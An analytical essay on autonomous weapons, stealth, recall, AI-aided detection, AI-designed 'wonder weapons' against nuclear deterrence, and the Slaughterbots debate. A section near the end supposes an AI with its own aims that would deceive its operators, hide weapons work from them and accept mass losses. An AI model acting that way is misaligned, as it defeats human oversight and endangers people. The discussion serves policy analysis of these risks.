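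Autonomy is easy to develop in secret because it is mostly software. A drone looks the same before and after an update that lets it choose targets. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a government would have trouble demonstrating its automation to an adversary even if it wanted to.

### The trade between concealment and recall

An enemy listening for radio signals can detect a remotely piloted drone whenever it transmits. A weapon that can finish its task alone doesn't need to transmit. It can also operate where radio barely works. Seawater absorbs most radio waves within a short distance, so nobody can steer a deeply submerged vehicle by live video the way pilots steer drones.

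However, when a weapon keeps radio silence to hide from the enemy, its owner can no longer watch what it is doing and may be unable to call it back. The weapon would have to transmit for its owner to watch it, but it only needs to receive a signal to be recalled. Crewed submarines already receive radio broadcasts under water without answering, and a silent drone could in principle carry a receiver for an order to abort. A government that says its silent weapon cannot have a recall function should therefore have to explain why.

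Jamming, hills or deep water may stop a recall order from reaching the weapon. Operators who receive no video won't know that the weapon is about to hit a school bus, so they could recall it only for reasons they learn of elsewhere, such as a ceasefire. An enemy could also hack the weapon through its receiver. Horowitz and colleagues raise this problem with Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater weapon now known as Poseidon. It may not be recallable, and adding a recall function would create a risk of hacking.

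Designers can partly compensate by setting limits in advance. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) distinguishes "control-by-design" from a person's ability to terminate an attack, which it likens to an insurance policy. A silent weapon can still have control-by-design, since its makers can confine it to an area, restrict the objects it may attack and make it shut down after a set time. *Meaningful human command* (2023) similarly proposes that people give such weapons directives beforehand. These measures address only the problems that somebody foresaw, and they do not meet the Red Cross's call, reported in the same paper, for effective supervision and timely intervention and deactivation.

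The longer a weapon is out of contact, the more it matters that its owner cannot recall it. Suppose, for illustration, that each day brings a 1 per cent chance of news that would make the owner cancel the attack. The chance that such news arrives too late is less than one in ten thousand for a drone that strikes ten minutes after its last contact, and about 26 per cent for a submarine that has been silent for thirty days.

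### Aircraft, submarines and small drones

Publicly known weapons combine the kinds of stealth in different ways. The entries below are judgements based on public reporting.

| Example | Low signature | Lost in clutter | Concealed before use | Hard to attribute | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth combat drone, such as the GJ-11 | Yes | No | Slightly | No, few states have one | Operators |
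| Large uncrewed submarine | Yes | Partly | Yes | Possibly | People, in publicly known plans |
| Small drone near the ground | Partly, from its size | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely, in open war | Usually a pilot |
| Ukraine's June 2025 attack | Partly, from the drones' size | Yes | Yes | No, Ukraine claimed it | People |

The aircraft with the most elaborate stealth seem to leave the use of weapons almost entirely to people. China's GJ-11 drone has a tailless shape, radar-absorbing coatings and an internal weapons bay, but Chinese state television said that operators control its whole flight from a command cabin. Newdick (2026), in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*, reported that Beijing was also promoting the drone's first live-fire strike and its flights alongside crewed fighters. China says that a related drone, the GJ-21, has taken off from a ship and landed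 back on it, according to Trevithick (2026), in *Stealthy GJ-21 Drone Has Launched And Recovered From Type 076*. All of these claims come from a government promoting its own weapons, and no outsider has published a measurement of the GJ-11's radar signature. If operators do control the whole flight from a cabin, China accepts some radio traffic, and so some risk of detection, to keep them in control.

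The United States is developing uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly with crewed fighters. In October 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) described a fighter pilot giving one of them high-level directives from the air. On 2 December, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported that another had since fired a missile from an internal bay, which hides the missile from radar until launch. In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the US Air Force promised that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a person keeps command of them at all times. General Dale White also said in the announcement that they could carry out the firing sequence autonomously within limits set by the pilot. The two statements are compatible if the person decides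 to fire and the machine performs the steps. But command "at all times" requires a working link, which an enemy will try to break, and the Air Force can keep its promise when the link fails only if the aircraft holds its fire.

In October 2024, Russia shot down its own S-70, a large stealth drone, after it flew uncontrolled into Ukrainian territory (Black, Kennedy and Lucas 2024, *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine*). Jennings wrote in *Ukraine conflict* that footage appeared to show a crewed Russian aircraft shooting it down, though the video did not settle which type. Nobody has publicly established why control failed, so the incident isn't evidence against autonomy in particular. Still, the Russians could stop the S-70 only because they knew where it was and had an aircraft close enough to reach it, and better stealth makes a drone harder for its owner to find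 and shoot down too.

Communication is harder under water. Operators can rarely contact large uncrewed submarines such as the American Orca and the Australian Ghost Shark, so the submarines have to navigate alone for long periods. That doesn't make them autonomous weapons, because steering a course doesn't involve selecting a target. The US Navy has planned to use the Orca to lay mines. The submarine still wouldn't select targets, but the mines would be autonomous weapons under the Red Cross definition.

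People would presumably choose the Poseidon torpedo's target before launch, perhaps a port, so the weapon would fall outside all three definitions. Yet it may be impossible to recall. A ballistic missile cannot be recalled either, but it arrives within about half an hour. A torpedo travelling 8,000 kilometres at 80 kilometres an hour would take more than four days, and the war might end in that time. A rule that covers only weapons that select their own targets would miss this danger.

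Small drones are protected by their size, their low flight and the short time between their appearance and the explosion, rather than by special coatings or deep water. They are noisy, and most of them transmit radio signals. Autonomy makes the most difference for these weapons because a cheap drone without an antenna doesn't emit the signals that most often give it away, although anyone nearby can still see and hear it.

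### The June 2025 attack on Russian air bases

On 1 June 2025, in an operation it called Spider's Web, Ukraine's security service (SSU) attacked Russian bombers with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. The planning took about 18 months, and some of the drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying. Ukraine launched 117 drones and struck four air bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. In *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'*, the service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and caused more than $7 billion in damage.

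Independent counts are much lower. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), which compared video of the attack with satellite images, found 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. The think tank CEPA cited open-source estimates of at least 22 destroyed or damaged, which matches Janes' total only if the eight possible cases are included. Janes also reported a failed attempt on a fifth base. Even the lower losses are serious, because Russia no longer builds some of these bombers.

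The drones in Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web were cheap and had no special stealth features. Kateryna Bondar explains in CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* that Russian air defences missed them mainly because they were small, flew low and took off close to their targets. The attack's stealth came mostly from hiding the drones until launch. Ukraine did not try to hide its responsibility and soon published its own videos of the attack.

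Autonomy had a supporting role. The security service said that some drones lost their signal, used AI to switch to a planned route, and set off their warheads automatically on reaching "a specific target". Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) also describes drones keeping to their paths while pilots were briefly cut off. But Interfax-Ukraine reported that the service's head, Vasyl Maliuk, said each operator was assigned a particular aircraft to attack. Janes judged that operators probably steered the final approach, and Bondar found no public confirmation of autonomous strikes. On this evidence, people selected the targets and the drones were at most semi-autonomous.

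The attack is therefore a poor example of autonomy producing stealth, although articles about AI in war often cite it. A country could repeat most of it without AI. Chatham House warns that versions of the technology are available to many other states and to non-state groups. Self-targeting software would let such an attacker operate without the radio link, but the attacker would then be unable to call off drones already in the air.

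### AI as a means of detection

AI can also make hidden weapons easier to find, especially by combining weak evidence from several sensors. Suppose a radar, a microphone and a camera each have a 40 per cent chance of detecting a drone and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent. If any one sensor can raise the alarm, the defender detects 78 per cent of drones, but the false alarm rate rises to 14 per cent. If the alarm requires two sensors, the defender detects 35 per cent, and the false alarm rate falls below 1 per cent. Better software can improve on both rules by weighing the strength of each signal and tracking it over time. Combining sensors helps less when they fail together, as they may in a storm.

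By 2024, Ukraine had put up thousands of cheap microphones across the country, and software combined their reports to track incoming drones by sound. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017, uses AI to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone video, and later versions also use other kinds of data. China is interested in AI partly for nuclear warning. Horowitz and colleagues write that Chinese officials fear a sudden attack by low-signature weapons that their sensors would miss. China is investing in AI decision support partly to avoid such misses, even though a system tuned to miss nothing will tend to produce more false alarms. Several countries also hope AI will help them find nuclear submarines, a much harder search.

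Hiding may still be possible despite these programmes. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) expresses doubt that AI will give commanders the all-seeing view that American planners had wanted for decades, and suggests that AI might help deception more. A later RAND study, summarised in the MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, lists hiding versus finding as one of four contests that AI could change, and recommends using AI for deception.

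How much AI can help detect stealthy weapons probably depends on the kind of stealth. It should help most against clutter, where sensors already collect the necessary data but people can't sort through it fast enough. It can do less against a very low signature, because software cannot recover a signal that no sensor received. Concealment before use may be the hardest to defeat. The lorries in Russia drove on public roads, and nothing about their appearance marked them as weapons. Chatham House noted that unverified videos showed Russian authorities checking lorries after the attack. With good records of owners and routes, software could help them decide which lorries to stop, but an inspector would still have to look inside.

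## Whether AI could design new stealthy weapons that decide a war

Better software for combining sensor data would gradually change how easily forces can hide or be found, but some writers expect AI to invent weapons and sensors so advanced that their owner could win a major war almost without losses. Analysts at RAND call such an invention a wonder weapon. Winning this way would be hardest against a rival with nuclear weapons. Such a rival usually has a second-strike capability, meaning that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, so even a much stronger opponent has good reason not to attack it.

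### The claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of the claim in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, would amount to billions of tireless scientists and engineers, who would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. New sensors would find the quietest submarines and the lorries that carry nuclear missiles. Millions or billions of stealthy "mouse-sized autonomous drones" would get behind enemy lines and sabotage the rival's nuclear forces, and improved missile defences would shoot down any missiles that survived. He thought that a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

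Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, yet an American-led coalition of roughly equal size destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. He puts the losses at 292 people for the coalition and 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq. He estimates that the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and argues that a side can win this completely without godlike inventions. That seems right, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition had also already built its advanced equipment in quantity and trained its crews on it for years, which made its lead much more useful than one that exists only in a research laboratory.

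RAND's version is more cautious and covers more kinds of invention. Jim Mitre told a US Senate subcommittee that the sudden appearance of a wonder weapon was one of five problems that very capable AI might cause (Mitre 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). His example was software so good at breaking into enemy computers that it would allow a "splendid first cyber strike". The phrase adapts "splendid first strike", an old term for a nuclear attack that destroys a rival's whole arsenal before the rival can respond.

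*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is mainly about how rivals would react. According to the summary by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues in *AI and International Security* (2026), it argues that no state could accept the prospect of another state gaining complete dominance or losing control of its AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore expect rivals to sabotage any AI project that comes close to either.

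The claim that AI will produce a decisive stealthy weapon depends on five premises:

1. AI greatly speeds up military research.
2. Weapons that could do the job are physically possible.
3. Their owner can test them and build enough of them.
4. Rivals do not notice, or do not respond in time.
5. The result is decisive, even against a state with nuclear weapons.

The five premises are not independent, because extremely fast research would make it easier to build the weapons and harder for anyone else to respond. People who expect a sudden leap in AI therefore tend to find the whole chain plausible. If the premises were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third.

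### How much AI speeds up weapons research

AI can now make original discoveries in some fields. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours.

The year's results in cryptography are closer to military use. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the attack. The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so the discovery gave no one a weapon. But codebreaking is one of four examples that Pruet and colleagues, in a paper for OpenAI, give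 of scientific advances that could upset nuclear deterrence, because an attacker might read or forge a rival's messages.

Mathematics and cryptography are unusually well suited to AI, because a computer can check almost at once whether a proof is valid or an attack on a code works. Pruet and colleagues note that AI has so far progressed most on problems with clear right and wrong answers. Weapons research also has clear failures, but engineers usually have to build something and test it on a range or at sea to discover them. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how water moves around a submarine's hull, but the new proof about them won't help a shipyard make a quieter propeller.

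Suppose that design and calculation take half of a ten-year weapons programme, and building and testing take the rest. If AI did all the design and calculation instantly, the programme would still take five years. It could run ten times faster only if the work that AI cannot speed up took no more than a tenth of the original time. A rich state can run many tests at once, and good simulations can replace some of them. But simulations are least reliable where the physics or the enemy's behaviour is poorly known, which is often the case with a new weapon.

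Experts disagree widely about AI's overall effect on science. Microsoft's chief executive hopes AI will fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI might slow science down if it improves the predictions of wrong theories and so keeps researchers using them for longer. Pruet and colleagues, who quote both views, wrote in February 2026, before the results described above, that they had found very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. Those results are good evidence that AI can make important discoveries, but they don't show much about how fast it can do work that needs a ship, a furnace or a firing range. The premise is therefore well supported for codebreaking and other software, but much less so for drones and sensors.

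Pruet and colleagues illustrate what success would mean with an example from undersea sensing. If AI made the field advance ten times faster from 2030, navies would have sensors by 2040 that planners would not have expected until 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles until late in this century. Before the last one deployed, the science of finding submarines would already be fifty years beyond the level once expected at the end of that submarine's life.

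The tenfold increase is an assumption, not a forecast. Even if it happened, a century's progress in sensing might not be enough to find every submarine. Navies have been listening for submarines for more than a century, and modern submarines are much harder to hear than those of 1918 because their designers made progress too. AI would presumably also help designers make submarines quieter. The hunters would still have one advantage, because a navy can fit a new sensor within a few years but keeps a submarine's hull in service for about four decades.

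### What physics allows

Nobody has shown that the proposed sensors and drones would break a law of physics, but physics does make them difficult to build. For example, a submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the earth's magnetic field, which a sensitive instrument can detect. The disturbance fades with roughly the cube of the distance, so a sensor a thousand times more sensitive would at best detect the submarine from ten times further away. Superconductors, which carry current without resistance, make extremely sensitive magnetic sensors, but they have to be kept very cold. Pruet and colleagues report that AI is beginning to help in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, with no confirmed breakthrough so far.

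Mouse-sized drones have very little room for a battery. The smallest military drones fly for well under an hour, while many nuclear missiles stand hundreds of kilometres inland, in silos built to withstand nearby nuclear explosions. A better battery would extend the drones' range but would not help them breach a silo. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers an attack in which miniature drones temporarily block missile launches, and judges it unlikely to stop all of them. Dozens of warheads might remain for retaliation. A Lawfare article about Aschenbrenner's claim expresses uncertainty about whether he is right and suggests that arsenals might prove quite resistant.

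Aschenbrenner also appeals to weapons that nobody has thought of yet, such as a way to deactivate all nuclear weapons from a distance. Nobody can rule such weapons out, but it is hard to learn much from the possibility. The political scientist James Fearon makes this objection in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that if writers may credit AI with any power that physics permits, the possible threats are endless and there is no sensible way to prepare for them. He prefers to start from what even a superintelligence could not do, such as predict a route that a general had just chosen by tossing a coin in a closed room.

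Edward Geist of RAND goes further, arguing that combining all the sensor data needed to find a whole nuclear arsenal may be computationally intractable, meaning that no realistic computer could do it in the time available. But proofs of intractability usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and engineers often get good answers to such problems most of the time. This doesn't fully answer Geist, because an attacker who must find everything needs more than that. Still, his argument is a weak basis for certainty that the search will fail. Even Sam Winter-Levy, who shares his general view, told 80,000 Hours that he might not go as far as Geist.

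### Testing and building

A brilliant design has no military value until someone builds it. Fearon points out that turning an idea into a working weapon takes factories, production methods and many small decisions, and that soldiers then have to learn to use it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the effect of AI depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it, and compared a military that cannot do so to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". The Pentagon's Replicator programme stalled even though it needed no new science.

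Aschenbrenner expects robots to solve the production problem. He argues that once machines can do all physical labour, robot factories could build more robot factories and soon produce billions of drones. But somebody has to build the first factories with ordinary labour and supply them with metals, chips and electricity. He concedes that "many frictions" could slow things down. This growth may be possible, but it would come later than superintelligence, and a rival could use the delay.

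Testing may be an even greater obstacle. A state can test parts of such a weapon fairly well, for instance by using a new sensor to hunt its own submarines or to follow a rival's in peacetime. But to be 95 per cent confident that the sensor finds submarines at least 99 per cent of the time, a navy would need about 300 independent trials without a miss. The trials would also have to resemble a war, when enemy crews would try much harder to hide and might use decoys the navy had never encountered.

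Nobody can rehearse a complete disarming strike. Fearon writes that such a strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that all have to work on the first attempt, and he doubts that AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. A hypothetical plan with 1,000 essential steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. Backups would improve those odds, but planners would still have to guess which failures they had overlooked.

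### Submarines

Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wrote one of the fullest replies to the idea that AI will end nuclear deterrence. They published it in Foreign Affairs and explained it at length to 80,000 Hours. A state could escape retaliation by destroying all its rival's nuclear weapons, cutting the communications its rival needs to launch them, or shooting them down in flight. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI would help with each method but would probably not make any of them reliable.

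Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy because they are so hard to find. Navies have tens of millions of square miles of ocean to search. Seawater blocks radar and light, so they rely mostly on sound, which the ocean bends and scatters in complicated ways. Waves and ships also make a lot of background noise. That noise is increasing as commercial shipping grows, while submarines are getting quieter. They are so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater because neither crew has heard the other, as a British and a French missile submarine did in 2009.

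AI might help find submarines by combining sonar recordings, magnetic readings, satellite radar images of the sea's surface and intercepted messages. Uncrewed underwater vehicles could patrol continuously and add more data. Winter-Levy thinks covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them, since most have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. Some would also have to operate in waters where the other side could sabotage them.

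A country whose submarines were being hunted could jam sensors, send out decoys, or feed the hunters false data. Russia and China can keep their missile submarines near home, where their own underwater sensors and other forces help protect them. Fearon mentions a suggestion that submarines could move into large lakes, out of reach of enemy ships.

An attacker would have to find and destroy all of these submarines at almost the same moment. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could mean losing dozens of cities. The table uses invented probabilities and assumes the attacker finds or misses each target independently of the others.

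| Chance of finding each target | Chance of finding all 10 submarines | Chance of finding 10 submarines and 50 mobile launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

A sensor that finds 95 per cent of submarines would be a historic achievement, yet an attacker using it against a fleet of ten would miss at least one about 40 per cent of the time. That figure assumes that the chance of finding each submarine is independent of the others, which is a simplification. If the sensor worked against either every submarine in the fleet or none of them, the attacker would have a 95 per cent chance of finding all ten and a 5 per cent chance of finding none, which would be the worst possible outcome for the attacker. The attacker would also have to sink the submarines it found.

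Stefanick (2025), whose work Winter-Levy cites, concluded that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable for at least 20 years. He argues that navies can use the same technologies to protect their own submarines, and that protection will probably improve faster than the threats. An article from City St George's, University of London, argues instead that AI, sensor networks and uncrewed vessels are making submarines harder to hide. Both could be right, because individual submarines could become easier to find while finding all of them at once remains very unlikely.

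The Cold War offers a partial precedent for a sudden advantage. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even then, according to Winter-Levy, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

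### Mobile missiles, command networks and missile defence

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large lorries, which they hide in tunnels or under netting and move at night or under cloud. AI is better suited to finding these lorries than to searching at sea. Satellites and other sensors already collect more data than human analysts can examine, and software can learn to recognise the launchers from the many pictures taken at public parades. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker had to search. It could also reduce the area to bombard, which matters because an attacker has a limited number of warheads.

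Many of the countermeasures are cheap. A state can build dummy launchers, cover more roads with netting, or have its crews drive faster and move more often. In a crisis, it might attack the satellites tracking its launchers. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's, so a country that is behind in technology can still make the search much harder. However, lorries carrying nuclear missiles are more likely to crash when they drive faster.

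Winter-Levy is least certain about the networks that carry launch orders. The American network consists of more than 150 systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, too deep for even a direct nuclear hit to destroy. AI would not change that, but it could help an attacker break into the computers, and Mitre's cyber strike is most plausible against these networks. The attacker could not test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and the intrusion might look like the start of a nuclear attack. Even complete success might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Perimeter system served a similar purpose.

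A cyber attack would also do mostly temporary damage. Fearon argues that the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim restored its communications. Winter-Levy thinks such an attack might be most useful for delaying a response while other forces hunted for submarines and launchers.

Missile defence has the worst prospects. Interceptors would have to hit warheads travelling at around 20 times the speed of sound, and an attacker could add dummy warheads, which cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy puts the cost of one possible American system at about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and that system might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably destroy a single North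 Korean missile soon after launch, because most of them would be over the wrong part of the world at any moment. A state that expected its missiles to fail could also deliver warheads in other ways, such as with a torpedo like Russia's Poseidon.

### If there is no time for countermeasures

Much of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's reply assumes that the defender has time to act, as they acknowledge. They say the outcome depends on how fast AI progress gives one state an advantage and how fast others adapt. If the advantage comes before others adapt, it creates what they call "windows of vulnerability". Lalwani says a very fast rise in AI capabilities could really change the calculation.

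*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* develops this objection with a counterfactual. If the United States had acquired a modern long-range missile in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, American leaders would have been strongly tempted to strike, and Soviet leaders to attack before they did. In reality the missile arrived in stages, and each side had time to protect its forces. The essay argues that AI could remove this delay, and that a nuclear arsenal therefore mainly gives its owner time to develop its own AI.

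Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that the attacker's AI could also defeat each countermeasure faster than the defender invents the next. He estimates that a state would need two to five years to reach this position after gaining a large enough lead in AI. The defender could not design and build a new class of submarine in that time, but it would have plenty of time for other useful steps, such as making decoys, dispersing launchers, adding warheads or putting forces on higher alert. The argument therefore holds only if the period is shorter or the rival does not realise it is in danger.

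A rival might well not realise that another country had made such a breakthrough. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that American aircraft picked up radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test within weeks, whereas the satellite Sputnik in 1957 and recent cheap AI models from the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised people who thought they knew how advanced their rivals were. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could make a major discovery inside a datacentre with almost nothing visible from outside. Something like this has already happened in cryptography, where OpenAI and Anthropic said on 5 December 2026 that they had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found.

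But a discovery is much easier to hide than a billion drones. Building weapons in large numbers takes factories, raw materials and workers. Winter-Levy likewise argues that a rival would see missile defences or ocean sensors going up, but might never learn that new software was extracting far more from the data satellites already collect.

The most plausible secret weapon would therefore be software, either for finding targets or for breaking into networks. It would need little new production and could be ready soon after the discovery, but it could not destroy warheads by itself. The attacker would still have to use its existing missiles, aircraft and submarines, which would be no faster or more numerous than before. Aschenbrenner's tiny drones might make up for this limitation, but building enough of them would require the kind of industrial build-up that a rival is most likely to notice.

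### Whether the result would be decisive

Most states have no nuclear weapons, so a new weapon could be decisive against them without defeating nuclear deterrence. The coalition's victory over Iraq is a reasonable guide to what could happen to them. Fearon accepts that the first country to make good use of AI in battle might take territory from a non-nuclear state, or less important territory from a nuclear one. He guesses that once several states had the technology, it would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground and better targeting makes that more dangerous.

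Whether a new stealthy weapon could decide a war against a nuclear state depends on how much retaliation the attacker would accept. The dominant view among academics is that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal is nearly worthless, because the remaining tenth could still devastate the attacker. The other view, which has long guided American policy, sees a real difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and favours weapons that limit the damage. A government that holds this second view might value an imperfect weapon enough to build it, even without believing in a perfect first strike.

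*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* draws a different conclusion for each possible target. An American lead in AI would probably not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could use it to protect its forces. Russia has many nuclear weapons but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its economy and armed forces might slowly become obsolete. Smaller nuclear powers, with fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them, would be the most vulnerable to a disarming strike. The distinction is sensible, but the slow decline predicted for Russia differs from sudden defeat by a decisive new weapon. It resembles the collapse of the Soviet Union, which took decades and involved no such weapon.

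A decisive weapon might also bring its owner less power than expected. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. It later lost wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan to opponents with far worse technology. Winter-Levy and Lalwani use these cases to argue that technological supremacy does not automatically bring political supremacy. The nuclear case is weaker evidence than it looks, because American leaders in the late 1940s had few bombs and expected a long war if they used them. Leaders would be more tempted to use a weapon that really promised victory without losses.

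Aschenbrenner's claim looks unlikely to hold against large nuclear powers if AI progress takes years to turn into weapons. It is more credible against countries with few or no nuclear weapons, or if progress is extremely fast and mostly in software. Nobody has good evidence about how likely that kind of progress is. AI's discoveries in 2026 are a reason to take the claim more seriously than critics did in 2025, but they don't make sea trials or factory construction any faster.

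### The danger of a false belief

A government might start a war because it fears a decisive weapon that does not exist. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. If they think a rival will soon be able to destroy their nuclear forces, attacking the rival's AI programme may seem safer than waiting. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, warns that such a state may feel compelled to strike first.

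Pruet and colleagues explain the incentive with a two-country scenario. If AI brings its benefits gradually, the country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. But if it expects the leader to gain a decisive advantage suddenly, it may prefer the certain losses of a war now to a worse defeat later. This reasoning depends only on what the country expects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weaker country would lose 20 units in a war now and 100 if it were defeated by a wonder weapon. It does better to wait if its leaders put the chance of such a defeat at 10 per cent, but to attack if they put it at 30 per cent. Boasting by a company or a minister could raise their estimate by that much.

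The leading state could make the opposite mistake and trust a weapon that doesn't work. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Her point is that many doubts would hold a leader back, and most leaders probably would hesitate. The inability to test the system should make a cautious leader doubt it, but it would also prevent anyone from proving an overconfident leader wrong.

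Less dramatic responses are also risky. A state that fears for its arsenal may build more warheads or let junior commanders launch them if they lose contact with the capital. These steps protect its ability to retaliate but make accidents and unauthorised launches more likely. Lalwani therefore advises governments to be careful when they talk about racing to build a wonder weapon, since a rival may act on what they say even if the weapon never appears.

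### An AI with aims of its own

Everything so far concerns states that use AI as a tool, with people deciding what to build and whether to attack. Aschenbrenner wants to keep it that way for as long as possible. He suggests using superintelligent systems for research in an isolated environment and deploying only the more limited weapons they invent. People could then examine a weapon before using it, though they might struggle to understand a design far beyond their own abilities.

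An AI that sought such weapons for its own ends would be a different problem, and Mitre lists AI acting as an independent agent separately from wonder weapons. Nuclear deterrence works on governments because they value their cities and their own survival. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argued that an AI might accept losing 99 per cent of its own side, since surviving copies could rebuild the rest. The essay's author agreed that any attacker willing to absorb more damage needs a smaller advantage before it strikes, and added that the same applies to an authoritarian government that cares little about its civilians.

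Copies of software still need computers, electricity and people or robots to maintain them, and a nuclear war would destroy much of this. An AI without its own factories would have to persuade or deceive people into building its weapons. It would face the same problems as a state in testing and producing them, and would have to hide the work from its operators as well as from foreign rivals. It might fear retaliation less than a government does, but until robots can run an economy without human help, it would find weapons harder to build than a government would.

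## Whether swarms of small drones could become weapons of mass killing

Drones that could not disarm a nuclear power might still kill large numbers of civilians. Since the mid-2010s, some AI researchers have argued that small autonomous drones could become weapons of mass destruction, a term that usually means nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The debate is often about "swarms", which strictly means drones that coordinate. But the argument depends mostly on the number of drones, so it also applies to thousands of drones that don't coordinate.

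### The argument of "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, released a short film called "Slaughterbots". In it, a fictional chief executive shows off tiny drones that recognise faces, and boasts that $25 million worth of them could kill half the people in a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder politicians and student activists. Russell presented the film to diplomats at the CCW talks in Geneva, and within weeks it had more than two million views.

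Russell (2016) had already explained in *Robots in war* that a million rifles can kill a huge number of people only if a million soldiers carry them, and that supporting so many soldiers takes almost a whole country. A million autonomous weapons would need just a few people to buy and program them. With such weapons, Russell told Crowder (2017) in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, "you can have as much death as you want." An attacker who needs no pilots is limited by money instead of manpower.

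The Rwandan genocide of 1994 shows how much manpower mass killing used to take. Its organisers had to recruit a great many killers, who murdered at least half a million people, mostly with machetes and small arms. Piloted drones also require many people. According to *Stronger together* (2026), even the smallest can need up to six people to control and maintain it, so flying 10,000 at once might take 60,000 people. The number of people needed per drone is already falling, even without full autonomy. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* cites a 2007 study which predicted that nobody would reliably control more than five vehicles, and says that 100 is possible today.

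In the same interview, Russell conceded that someone with a few dozen drones may as well use pilots, who would do the job better, and that autonomy becomes necessary only for tens of thousands. So autonomy matters much less for the attacks a small terrorist group could mount than the film suggests.

### Scharre's objections and the film-makers' answer

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 directive, replied in December 2017. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) carries the opening of his article, which calls the film effective propaganda and "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology existed. His complaint, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes at length, was that the plot needs four further things to be true:

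- Governments mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence exists.
- Governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

He considered these assumptions questionable at best. He disputed only the scale of the danger, since he also thought nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons.

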